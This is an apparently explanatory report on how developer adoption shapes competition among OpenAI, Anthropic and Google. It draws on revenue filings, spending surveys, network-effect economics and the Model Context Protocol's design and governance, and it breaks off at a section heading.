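# How developer adoption shapes competition among frontier AI labs

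## The market in which developers buy AI models

Frontier labs are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. They sell chat products such as ChatGPT to the public and access to the underlying models to developers, who build the models into their own products or use them to automate work. A developer here may be a single programmer or a bank with thousands of engineers.

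The business is young and has grown very quickly. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) cites the company's share prospectus, which reports revenue of $41 million in 2023 (the first year of sales), $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. The second quarter of 2026 alone brought in $11.6 billion. Labs compete for developers partly for that money and partly in the hope that developers will stay, which depends a good deal on how they buy.

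### From an application to a model and back

A small company might sell a help-desk program with a button that summarises a customer's complaint. When someone presses it, the program gathers the complaint, the earlier messages and instructions that the company's developers wrote in advance. It sends these over the internet to an API, the interface through which a developer's software sends requests to a model and receives answers. The request includes a key that identifies the account to bill. Computers in a data centre run the trained model on the text, a step called inference, and send the summary back to the help desk's screen.

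Developers pay for AI models by the token, a small piece of text. Sellers price input and output tokens separately, and output tokens usually cost several times more. At hypothetical but realistic prices of $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a request with 3,000 input tokens and 300 output tokens would cost 0.9 cents plus 0.45 cents, or 1.35 cents. A help desk that made a thousand such requests a day would pay $13.50 a day.

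An agent is a program that uses a model over many steps. At each step it typically sends back much of what has happened so far, so one job can consume millions of tokens. Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, write, run and correct software in this way. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the latest edition of the venture capital firm's yearly report on corporate AI spending, puts agents at 80% of all tokens on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to hundreds of models.

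Who receives the 1.35 cents depends on how the maker of the help-desk application buys the model. If it sends requests straight to the lab, the lab takes the whole payment and covers the computing out of that. The application maker can also buy the same model from a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, which adds the charge to the bill for servers and storage. Or it can go through an aggregator like OpenRouter, which offers many labs' models through one API for a fee. The people at the help desk pay only the application maker, which charges a monthly price and keeps whatever remains after the model bill.

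Cloud marketplaces supplied 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Reuters calculated from the 2025 accounts that Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar that passed through them, as 龙 (2026) explains in Chinese in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. The cloud companies also earn money by renting computers to Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion for the first half of 2026, which works out to about another 15 cents per dollar of revenue.

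### Metered use, subscriptions and built-in models

The help-desk company pays by the token. Kahn reports that businesses billed by usage supplied roughly 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. Much of this revenue comes without a long commitment, as many contracts let the customer cut its usage or leave with little or no notice.

A programmer who subscribes to a coding agent pays a fixed monthly price and may use the agent up to some limit. The programmer gets a predictable bill, and the lab takes the risk that heavy users cost more to serve than they pay. Subscription revenue is therefore a poor guide to how much a model is used.

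In the third arrangement, the final customer doesn't choose the model. When a law firm buys contract-review software from Harvey, a legal AI company, Harvey's developers decide which lab's model the software uses. They could later switch to another lab's model, and the lawyers might not notice.

In this last market, labs both supply application makers and compete with them. Menlo Ventures estimates that spending on the labs' own coding agents rose from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9 times, to $10 billion. Some of that $10 billion presumably goes to the labs as API fees, so adding up the revenues of every company in the chain would count some dollars twice.

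One reason to distrust totals for "the AI market" is that they cover different kinds of spending. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four estimates published in 2025, ranging from Menlo's $37 billion to Gartner's $1.478 trillion. Menlo's estimate covers generative AI in American companies, while Gartner's covers all AI spending worldwide. Menlo's also excludes chips, model serving by cloud companies, and AI features inside existing software, according to a footnote in Menlo Ventures (2025). A year later, the firm put its 2025 figure at $33 billion and labeled it "deployment" spending.

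### Network effects, switching costs and multi-homing

Three terms from economics help in judging whether developers, once won, will stay.

A product has a network effect if it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. A messaging app, for example, is worthless if nobody else is on it but becomes hard to do without once all your friends use it.

A switching cost is the money, work or risk involved in moving from one supplier to another. Opening an account at a new bank may be free, but moving your salary, rent and standing payments to it takes an afternoon, and something may go wrong.

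Multi-homing means using several competing suppliers at the same time, like a taxi driver who keeps two ride-hailing apps open and takes whichever fare comes first.

Network effects and switching costs can protect a leader whose product has fallen behind. Multi-homing, or using several providers at once, weakens that protection because the customer already has an account with the rival.

Many businesses that pay for AI buy it from more than one supplier. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks which AI suppliers its customers pay. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that in October 2026, 56.8% of these businesses paid for some AI product, 44.8% paid Anthropic and 40.6% paid OpenAI. The Anthropic and OpenAI shares add up to 85.4%, which is 28.6 points more than the share that paid for any AI. So at least 28.6% of the businesses, or half of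 those that bought any AI, paid both labs that month. The true overlap is higher if some businesses bought only from other suppliers.

A firm that buys from more than one lab can't necessarily switch between them easily. It may pay OpenAI for office staff who use ChatGPT and Anthropic for engineers who use Claude Code, but still have trouble moving either kind of work to the other supplier.

### Who leads, and by which measure

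The two best-known spending surveys differ on which lab leads, and each ranks first a lab that its publisher has invested in. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimates that Anthropic receives 55% of what enterprises spend on model APIs, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, by the venture firm a16z (Andreessen Horowitz), puts OpenAI's share of companies' spending on models at about 56%. a16z is an investor in OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*.

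That looks bad, but other differences between the surveys could explain at least part of the gap. The a16z survey is older, and its respondents were still forecasting their 2026 spending. Its age can't explain the whole gap, since Menlo already had Anthropic ahead in 2025, by 40% to 27%. The two firms also surveyed different people. According to The Decoder, a16z polled 100 executives at companies with revenue of at least $500 million. BigDATAwire's *Menlo Ventures Report* (2025) reports that Menlo's mid-2025 edition drew on 150 technical leaders at both startups and large enterprises. One would expect Anthropic to do well among startups that write a lot of code. Menlo's share also covers only API spending, whereas a16z describes spending on models more loosely.

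a16z cites a panel of about 1,000 mid-sized and large companies from the data firm Yipit, in which around 85% used OpenAI and about 55% used Anthropic. This outside data supports the view that OpenAI had more corporate customers at the time, but it doesn't show which lab received more money.

Ramp observes businesses' payments directly, so its records don't rely on people's estimates of their own spending. According to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026), the index covers more than 85,000 American businesses and counts a business as an adopter if it paid the supplier anything during the month. A $20 subscription therefore counts as much as a $2 million API bill. This matters because spending is concentrated among few businesses. Kharazian, who runs the index, finds that 1% of businesses supply 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic receive. The median firm spends $16.32 per employee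 per month on AI, and a typical firm in the top 1% spends $10,200.

Ramp's figures also have gaps. They cover only Ramp's customers, which are probably younger and more technical than American businesses overall. They exclude free use, and probably also companies that buy Claude through Amazon, since those payments would go to Amazon. The adoption count also doesn't separate developers' API accounts from office workers' chat subscriptions. Benaich compares Ramp's overall adoption figure for September, 55.9%, with a McKinsey survey in which nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation regularly uses AI. Both figures can be right, because an organisation can use AI without paying an AI company, and because McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from big firms.

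Token counts come closest to measuring how much work models do, but they differ widely from spending. According to Menlo Ventures, open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, account for 19% of enterprise use but only 4% of spending. If both shares describe the same buyers, a unit of use on a closed model brings in five to six times as much revenue as a unit on an open one. A ranking by tokens therefore favours cheap models and agents that use many tokens to get a job done. The most detailed public token counts come from OpenRouter, an aggregator whose customers have already decided to shop around. Large companies with direct contracts hardly appear in its data.

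Most comparisons of coding products use market share or revenue because user counts are hard to compare. A lab announcing its number of users can count everyone who opened the tool once last week or only those who pay for it. Users also differ widely in how much revenue they bring in. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) notes that business users of Claude who do not code bring in less than $75 a month on average, while 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000. In mid-2025, Menlo put Anthropic's share of the code generation market at 42% and OpenAI's at 21%, according to heise online's *Changing of the guard*. By February 2026, Claude Code alone was earning at a rate of more than $2.5 billion a year, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* reports.

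Revenue, finally, has the advantage of coming from the companies' own books. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* reports that OpenAI told investors it took in $10 billion in the same quarter. But the two labs count revenue differently. When a customer spends a dollar on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic records the full dollar as revenue and Amazon's cut as a marketing cost. OpenAI records only its own share of sales through some partners, and it has complained to investors that Anthropic's method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions.

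If 48% of Anthropic's sales still go through cloud providers, and those providers still keep 16% of those sales, the disputed part is a little under 8% of revenue. Removing it would lower the third-quarter figure from $17 billion to about $15.7 billion. OpenAI's complaint has some merit, since the gap amounts to billions over a year, but the two companies would still rank in the same order.

A second adjustment has the opposite effect. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said in an interview that half of its revenue comes from businesses and half from consumers, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026). That puts OpenAI's business revenue for the quarter at about $5 billion, including ChatGPT accounts for office staff. Anthropic's metered business sales, if they held at 80% of its total, came to between $13 billion and $14 billion. These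 figures are rough, but Anthropic's lead in developer revenue is probably wider than the headline revenues suggest.

### How the lead changed hands

At the end of 2023, OpenAI was far ahead on every measure. Menlo estimated that it had half of the enterprise market. Anthropic made $41 million that year. Menlo's reports contain the longest published series of figures on how the market has changed since then.

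| Menlo Ventures' estimate | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 50% | 12% | – |
| Late 2024 | 34% | 24% | – |
| Mid-2025 | 25% | 32% | 20% |
| 2025, full report | 27% | 40% | 21% |
| 2026, full report | 31% | 55% | 9% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the mid-2025 press release, Menlo Ventures' *Enterprise LLM Spend Reaches $8.4B as Anthropic Overtakes OpenAI* (2025), reports shares of usage, while the last two rows give shares of API spending. The shift from OpenAI to Anthropic is still clear enough. Menlo linked the first big movement to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024. Its 2024 report, in a passage quoted by Willison (2024), describes some enterprises leaving OpenAI's GPT-4 for that model when it became the best available. Anthropic was ahead about a year after the model's release.

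OpenAI's share rose between 2025 and 2026, although the last two rows are easy to misread as showing a decline. Google lost the most share, falling from 21% to 9% in a market that had grown several times over.

Anthropic overtook OpenAI in total company revenue later, in the second quarter of 2026. Friar said OpenAI's revenue grew 18% that quarter and nearly 50% in the third, when it reached $10 billion. Those figures imply that OpenAI's revenue was about $5.7 billion in the first quarter and $6.7 billion in the second. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. The accounting dispute involves far too little revenue to change which company led in either quarter.

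Ramp's records also date the change to spring 2026. Anthropic moved ahead among Ramp's businesses in May, by 41% to 39%, according to Begeek's *OpenAI revient sur Anthropic chez les professionnels* (2026). The two measures are constructed very differently but date the change to within weeks of each other, while Menlo dated it a year earlier among API buyers. Developers probably moved first, and other businesses followed once coding agents became good enough to run up large bills. Menlo Ventures considers the turning point to be Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, after which agent traffic on OpenRouter tripled within a week. However, Menlo's respondents may have leaned towards Anthropic from the start, in which case the gap between the two dates is partly due to sampling.

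Anthropic's revenue growth fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period of weaker practical model quality, when users disliked several Claude Opus releases and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) attributes OpenAI's recovery to new models, steep price cuts and a focus on agents. Although commentators wrote of a comeback, the two labs grew at nearly the same percentage rate that quarter, and the revenue gap between them widened because Anthropic added about $5.4 billion and OpenAI about $3.3 billion.

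Ramp's October figures, the most recent, can support either side. The share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.1 points to 44.8%, while OpenAI's stayed at 40.6%, so Anthropic's lead was about twice what it was in May. But spending on tokens grew faster at OpenAI, by 2.1% over the month compared with 0.5% at Anthropic. The share paying SpaceXAI, which sells the Grok models, rose fastest in Kharazian's data, from 4.1% in September to 6.3% in October.

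## Network effects between developers, tools and users

OpenAI's early lead among enterprises didn't last, which would be surprising if network effects in this market were strong.

*Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) distinguishes three ways in which users of a product can benefit one another. A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one. Owners of a personal computer help each other indirectly, because a bigger market attracts more software. A common car is easier to own than a rare one, because more mechanics know how to repair it.

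A telephone becomes more useful as more people own one, because its owner can call them. This effect hardly applies to developers, who don't reach each other through a model. An indirect network effect may apply instead, in which more users attract more tools that work with a lab's models, and more tools attract more users. Tutorials and experienced colleagues may also be easier to find for a widely used model, roughly as garages that can repair a car are easier to find for a popular make.

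### How much better a smaller rival must be

In Katz and Shapiro's model, a consumer's gain from buying a brand is r + v(y) − p. Here r is what the product is worth to that consumer on its own, v(y) is the extra value from a network of expected size y, and p is the price. Their brands don't differ in quality, but AI models do. A simple version for AI labs therefore adds a quality term for each supplier i:

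uᵢ = qᵢ + b·nᵢ − pᵢ

A user's benefit is u = q + bn − p, where q is the model's quality, n is the supplier's percentage share of users, b is the value to the user of each percentage point of that share, and p is the price. The term bn is the network benefit.

Call the larger supplier 1 and the smaller supplier 2. A user picks the smaller one if q₂ + b·n₂ − p₂ is greater than q₁ + b·n₁ − p₁. Rearranging gives

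(q₂ − p₂) − (q₁ − p₁) > b(n₁ − n₂)

The left side is the smaller lab's lead in quality net of price, and the right side is the handicap it has to overcome. With shares of 60% and 20%, and b = 0.1 per percentage point, the handicap is 0.1 × 40 = 4. If the units are dollars per month, the smaller lab must offer a model worth $4 more to the user, charge $4 less for an equally good one, or combine quality and price advantages that total $4.

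Katz and Shapiro assume that users choose a product based on how large they expect its network to be. This can make a leader's position self-fulfilling, because people pay more for the brand they believe will dominate. But developers have less reason to expect today's leader to stay ahead in a market where the lead has already changed hands. Katz and Shapiro also assume that each additional user adds less value than the one before. The straight-line version gives every user the same value, so it probably overstates the smaller network's handicap when both networks are already large.

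Now suppose every tool works with every model. Users of either lab can use tools built for the whole market, so n becomes 100 for everyone. Each lab's network benefit is then 0.1 × 100 = 10, so users compare the labs only on quality and price. The network benefit rises by 4 for users of the larger lab (from 6 to 10) and by 8 for users of the smaller lab (from 2 to 10). This difference explains why, in Katz and Shapiro's model, firms with large networks tend to oppose compatibility and firms with small ones tend to favour it. Farrell and Klemperer conclude that firms, especially dominant ones, probably seek incompatibility too often.

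Compatible tools may not remove the whole handicap. If tools account for 0.08 of the 0.1 and shared know-how for the other 0.02, opening up the tools cuts the required lead from 4 to 0.8. The remaining 0.8 depends on whether the know-how is specific to one lab.

### Tool makers as the other side of the market

The equation treats tools as something that simply arrives with users, but tool makers decide for themselves where to put their effort. Rochet and Tirole (2002), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, model a platform that has to attract two groups who want to deal with each other, such as cardholders and shops. The platform's profit is

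π = (p_B + p_S − c) × D_B(p_B) × D_S(p_S)

where p_B and p_S are the prices to buyers and sellers, c is the cost of a transaction, and the two D terms are the fractions of each group willing to take part at those prices. Because the fractions multiply, a platform that attracts half of the buyers and 40% of the sellers gets 20% of the possible transactions, and one with no sellers gets none. It can therefore pay to lose money on one group to bring in the other. Rochet and Tirole observe that makers of game consoles sold to players at a loss and charged game developers, while makers of operating systems supported developers and charged users.

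Competition among labs depends a great deal on whether tool makers multi-home, meaning they support several labs at once. Belleflamme and Peitz (2017), in *Platform Competition*, find that when one group can join several platforms and the other uses only one, platforms have monopoly power over the first group and compete for the second. Applied to AI, this means a tool maker that supports every lab gives none of them an advantage with users, but still needs each lab's permission to reach customers who use only that lab. Labs' power over tool makers is limited, though, because many businesses already pay both OpenAI and Anthropic.

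OpenAI tried early to build its own two-sided market. In March 2023 it introduced plugins, which let ChatGPT call outside services such as travel search. About a year later it began winding them down in favour of custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users set up with their own instructions, files and connections. Users had made more than 3 million of these by January 2024, when OpenAI opened the GPT Store, a directory of them. Custom GPTs ran only inside ChatGPT, so in the model's terms they formed an incompatible network with a very large n. This network didn't stop developers from moving to Anthropic that year. Much of a custom GPT was written instructions, which anyone could paste into another chatbot, and the services it called usually had APIs already.

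### How MCP connects a model to a tool

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a shared set of rules for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Connecting 10 applications to 100 tools could take 1,000 separate integrations without a shared protocol, but takes 110 implementations with one, because each application and each tool implements it once. In Stack Overflow's *No need for Ctrl+C when you have MCP* (2026), David Soria Parra, who created MCP at Anthropic with Justin Spahr-Summers, gives this multiplication of integrations as the reason for a protocol.

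An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data. The AI application that uses it is the host, and it contains a separate client for each server it talks to, as *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) explains. Suppose a help-desk company wants its program to look up customers' orders. Following the outline in *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), the process goes like this:

1. A developer writes a server for the order database. It offers a tool for finding orders, with a plain-English description of what the tool does and what input it needs.
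2. The help-desk program, acting as host, connects to the server and gets the list of tools.
3. The host puts the tools' names and descriptions into the model's input, along with the customer's complaint.
4. The model works out that it needs the order and produces a tool call containing the order number.
5. The client passes the call to the server, which searches the database and returns the result.
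6. The host adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes the reply.

The server does not depend on which lab's model the host uses. Soria Parra stresses that the protocol connects a data source to an application, not to a model. The help-desk company could replace Claude with one of OpenAI's models at step 3 without changing the server.

Servers can also supply resources, such as documents for the application to search, and prompts, which are ready-made text for the user to insert. According to *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026), the first version of MCP assumed that the server ran on the user's computer and that the client kept a connection open to it. Since July 2026, each request has carried all the information needed to answer it, so a tool maker with heavy traffic can spread requests over many machines.

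### Why Anthropic opened it and rivals adopted it

Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* (2024) says the company created the protocol because models were cut off from the data they needed and every new source required its own connector. In Latent Space's *The Creators of Model Context Protocol*, the two engineers behind it say the project was "not part of a big strategy" and began because one of them, Soria Parra, was tired of copying text between Claude's desktop application and his code editor. They modelled it on the Language Server Protocol, which had removed the need to build a separate integration for every pairing of code editor and programming language.

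Opening the protocol was also in Anthropic's commercial interest. In late 2024, the company trailed OpenAI among enterprises and by a much wider margin among consumers. Few tool makers would have built first for a format that worked only with Claude. With an open protocol, their tools could reach other companies' users as well as Anthropic's. Katz and Shapiro's model predicts this choice for a firm with a small network. The choice fits the engineers' account equally well, since a company can approve an idea because it's useful and inexpensive without working out the strategy.

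OpenAI's decision to support Anthropic's MCP looks harder to explain, since the model predicts that a leader will resist. On 26 March 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that "people love MCP and we are excited to add support across our products" (quoted in Dubach, *MCP vs A2A in 2026*). OpenAI added support first to its toolkit for building agents and planned to add it to ChatGPT's desktop application and the API, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI adds support for Anthropic's MCP LLM connectivity protocol* (2025). Google announced support within weeks.

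OpenAI adopted Anthropic's standard partly because it had few exclusive tools to protect. Its lead was in users, and it had closed its plugin store. Katz and Shapiro also distinguish standards that firms must agree on, where a large firm can refuse, from adapters that one firm can build alone. Honeywell built an adapter in the 1960s, a program that let its computers run software made for IBM's. Because Anthropic had published the specification, any lab could do the equivalent without Anthropic's permission. Anthropic's customers would have a growing stock of tools whether or not OpenAI joined. Joining gave OpenAI access to all of those tools, so it was the better choice even though it strengthened a rival's standard.

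### Who governs MCP

Anthropic ran MCP at first, then set up a formal process in July 2025 for anyone to propose changes. By early 2026, Soria Parra said, engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft steered it together. In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent called goose.

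According to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol*, the project's maintainers kept control of technical decisions after it was donated to the Agentic AI Foundation. The foundation handles money and strategy separately. The Stack reports that eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division, each paid $350,000 for influence over the foundation's direction, its budget and the approval of new projects. By October 2026 the foundation had 305 members, including Royal Bank of Canada and the US standards agency NIST (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

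Anthropic still has more influence than an ordinary member because Soria Parra remains a lead maintainer. But if it tried to change the protocol to favour Claude, its rivals could keep using the existing version or publish their own. That threat probably protects them more than their board seats do.

### How widely developers use it

*Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software kits in the month to 23 November 2026, up from more than 90 million a month a year earlier. Downloads are a loose measure of adoption because automated systems fetch the same package again every time they rebuild a program.

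Tool calls are closer to actual use. Calls from ChatGPT users in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). The January level isn't public and may have been tiny, since OpenAI was still extending MCP support in ChatGPT. At the database company Neon, calls grew about 14% a week from August, according to *Neon's Agents Pick MCP Over the CLI* (2026). At that rate, calls double every five or six weeks.

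*A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 148,919 distinct MCP-related projects on GitHub. The researchers kept the 33,319 that showed signs of serious work, and 93.7% of those used MCP to build something else rather than studying or extending the protocol. The number of new projects peaked in March 2026, but the later drop may not reflect a real decline, because the data were collected in June and newer projects had had less time to pass the filter.

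Ten MCP servers accounted for about 65% of the installations measured in AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs*, which lists 78,140 servers but could measure installations for only 24,806. The measure excludes servers that run remotely and need no installation, so the true concentration could be higher or lower.

### Apps, skills and plugin directories

Labs have since built new stores on top of the shared protocol, MCP. When OpenAI introduced apps inside ChatGPT in October 2025, it based them on MCP. An app can show a map or a seating plan in the chat, which plain MCP couldn't do, so Anthropic and OpenAI worked on a common standard for interfaces, according to Latent Space's *One Year of MCP*. The standard became MCP's first official extension in January 2026.

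Agent skills have also become an open standard. A skill is a folder of instructions, sometimes with small programs, that an agent uses to do a task such as filling in a company's expense form. Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and published the format two months later. Since the core of a skill is ordinary text, a rival's agent can read it too. A way to distribute skills through MCP servers entered testing in October 2026.

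PostHog, which makes software for analysing how people use products, built one MCP server that is listed in both Claude's connector directory and ChatGPT's plugin directory. In the week to 8 October 2026, Anthropic's models made 64.8% of the calls to it, OpenAI's 32.1% and xAI's 2.1%, according to PostHog's *MCP leaderboard*. Most of these figures rely on agents reporting which model they run on, and about a quarter of calls came with no report. Even so, this is a clear case of multi-homing, because customers of rival labs use the same server.

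The directories are still private. Soria Parra says Anthropic selects the servers in its marketplace and avoids listing several for the same service. A lab that decides which tool appears first can favour its own products or charge for placement, even if every tool follows the open protocol. That gives the lab power over tool makers, but its directory would attract users only if it had some good tools that the others lacked.

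### Whether know-how favours one lab

The remaining argument for lab-specific network effects is that developers benefit when other people use the same lab's tools. A programmer whose colleagues all use Claude Code can copy their settings and ask them for help. Katz and Shapiro mention that information is easier to find about popular brands and that buyers may take popularity as a sign of quality. Both advantages remain when tools become compatible. Employers may prefer a coding agent that applicants already know, which gives applicants a reason to learn whichever agent employers favor.

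A tool can also work better with one model without being exclusive to it. A tool maker who tests descriptions mainly on Claude will keep the wording that works best with Claude. Rochet and Tirole point out that a platform with better development kits draws effort away from its rivals even when developers remain free to support them. Hosts also differ in which parts of MCP they support. The protocol's creators deliberately allowed this because companies that make AI applications don't want those applications to all be the same.

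However, much of the know-how is easy to transfer. Developers instruct all the leading models in ordinary language, and advice on breaking up a task or checking an agent's work applies to Codex about as well as to Claude Code. The cost of moving a finished product is separate from these network effects, because a developer would face it even with no fellow users.

The tools are also easy to reproduce. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study of 116 official MCP servers in which 89% relied at least partly on an existing API, and 92% of the tools did little more than pass requests to one. If a lab had to rebuild its tools from scratch, it could start with the few that account for most use and have a model write much of the code. A new computer maker in 1985 faced a much larger obstacle because it had to persuade software companies to rewrite their programs.

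PostHog's data doesn't support the idea that the lab with the most traffic gets the best-fitting tools, though it is only a small test. If PostHog's server favoured Claude, calls from Claude's products should fail less often, but 4.8% of calls from Claude Code failed, compared with 2.0% from Codex. This doesn't show that the server favours OpenAI, because Claude users may have asked for harder things.

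On balance, network effects in the competition between labs look weak, and they look stronger within a single company than across the market. A programmer benefits much more from 50 colleagues who use the same agent than from 50,000 strangers who do. If this is right, the share that matters is each lab's share within a firm or team, and a rival can win customers one team at a time without first catching up across the market.

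### Evidence that would settle it

Market shares alone can't show whether developers benefit from others using the same model, because a good model is popular either way. Menlo put OpenAI's share at 50% and Anthropic's at 12% at the end of 2023. If each percentage point of share is worth b to a developer, one who left OpenAI for Anthropic then showed only that Anthropic's lead in quality, net of price, was worth more than 38b to them. Either b was small or the lead was large. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis complained decades ago that economists often claimed network externalities on poor evidence, and inferring them from market shares would repeat that mistake.

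OpenAI's adoption of MCP in 2025 offers a better test of whether tools create a strong network effect. It gave OpenAI's customers access to many more tools, which mattered to developers whose agents used tools but hardly at all to those who only used models to summarise text. If the effect is strong, the first group should have moved towards OpenAI more than the second in the following months. A new model that was especially good at using tools could still distort the result.

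The network effect from know-how could be tested on new employees who have never used a coding agent, at companies that pay for both Claude Code and Codex. Assigning them at random to teams that favour one or the other would separate the influence of colleagues from personal habit. If they mostly adopt their team's agent, even for work that the other does better, the effect is real. Its size could be measured by how much better the other agent has to be before they choose it.

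Tuning is the easiest to measure. Researchers could give several models the same tasks with the same MCP servers, then rewrite the tool descriptions to suit each model in turn and see how much the success rates change.

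## How revenue and usage data feed into the next model

Developers can make a lab stronger even if they gain little from one another. They pay the lab, they generate data by using its models, and the coding agents it builds for them can also work on its own research. Each of these could improve the next model, and a better model would attract more developers. But OpenAI lost its lead after 2023, which suggests that this cycle is not reliable.

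### From revenue to computing power

A customer's payment first covers the cost of answering that customer's requests. The lab can spend what remains on computing for training and experiments, and investors also put in more money as sales grow. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calls this a flywheel.

Anthropic's October 2026 share prospectus can be used to estimate how much customer revenue contributes to developing future models. As a share of revenue, the company's spending on computing and infrastructure fell from more than 1,000% in 2023 to 160% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网's *Anthropic递交338页S-1招股书 拟纳斯达克上市冲刺美国AI第一股* (2026), a Chinese summary of the filing. Revenue for that half-year was $16.3 billion, so computing and infrastructure cost about $7.8 billion. Serving customers cost $2.4 billion. If nearly all of that was computing,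 the other $5.4 billion presumably went mostly to training and experiments, which means each dollar of revenue was paying for about 33 cents of work on future models.

Investors have given Anthropic far more money than customers have. It has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's count, and had total sales of about $38 billion from 2023 to September 2026. But it still holds $131 billion, so the investors' money has paid for surprisingly little so far. That money may mainly serve to convince the companies that rent out computers that Anthropic can honour very large contracts.

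Those contracts commit Anthropic to more than $530 billion of spending on computing over the next eight to ten years, according to 虎嗅网, including $114.5 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft. Mowshowitz puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion, and Tsai (2026), in *Anthropic S-1*, quotes a journalist at The Register who puts them at nearly $1 trillion. The totals probably include different contracts. Even the smallest, spread evenly, comes to between $53 billion and $66 billion a year. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, so the company is betting that it will grow much larger.

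The cycle could break if Anthropic released a couple of disappointing models. Many of its customers can leave with little or no notice, while its computing contracts run for years, so it would have less revenue and the same bills. When growth slowed in the third quarter, however, prediction-market estimates of Anthropic's value fell by only about 4%, Mowshowitz reports, partly because traders already knew about the company's difficulties. The company went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

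Some of this money also goes to rivals. Google rents computing power to Anthropic and trains its own Gemini models, so when Anthropic grows, Google earns more to spend on competing with it. Google and Meta could each train frontier models for years without selling access to them. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, and Meta made about $62 billion, both mostly from advertising. But money alone hasn't won developers, as Google's shrinking share of enterprise API spending shows. Developer revenue matters most to a lab like Anthropic, which has no older business to fund it.

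### What a lab can learn from usage

In theory, a lab with more users sees more of its models' mistakes, corrects them in the next version and so attracts more users. The economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright model this process, which they call data-enabled learning, in *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023). They distinguish learning across users, in which a firm pools everyone's data, from learning within users, in which it learns from one customer's repeated use. A spelling checker learns across users when it picks up new slang from millions of writers, and within users when it remembers how you spell your colleagues' names.

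Learning within users gives existing customers a reason to stay, but only learning across users makes a product better for newcomers.

The size of the advantage depends on how quickly the returns to data diminish. Suppose one lab has four units of data and its rival has one. Later both have ten times as much, so the ratio is unchanged. The table shows the leader's advantage, in arbitrary units of value to a customer, for three simple learning curves (illustrations, not Hagiu and Wright's own functions).

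| How the product's value grows with data, D | Advantage at 4 units against 1 | Advantage at 40 units against 10 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to data: D | 3 | 30 |
| By the same amount with each doubling: log₂ D | 2 | 2 |
| Towards a ceiling of 10: 10D/(D + 1) | 3 | 0.7 |

With the last curve, the leader still has four times as much data as its rival but loses most of its advantage, because the rival has also learned nearly everything there is to learn. Customers may also choose a product today because they expect it to improve.

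Hagiu and Wright say in *When Data Creates Competitive Advantage* that people usually overestimate the advantage that data confers. In *Data-enabled learning*, a separate article on policy, they judge that network effects from data are usually weaker than ordinary ones and less likely to lock customers in.

Data may matter more than arguments from diminishing returns suggest, because those arguments tend to consider a firm learning by itself. In the model in *Competing Bandits* (2020), firms learn by experimenting on their users, and some experiments go badly. Users who get poor service can leave for a competitor, so the firm has fewer people to learn from and falls further behind. A small lead in data can grow this way until one firm has most of the market. The model seems to fit a search engine better than an AI lab, though, because a lab that loses users can still pay experts to write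 examples or train its models on problems whose answers a computer can check.

### A measured gain from programmers' corrections

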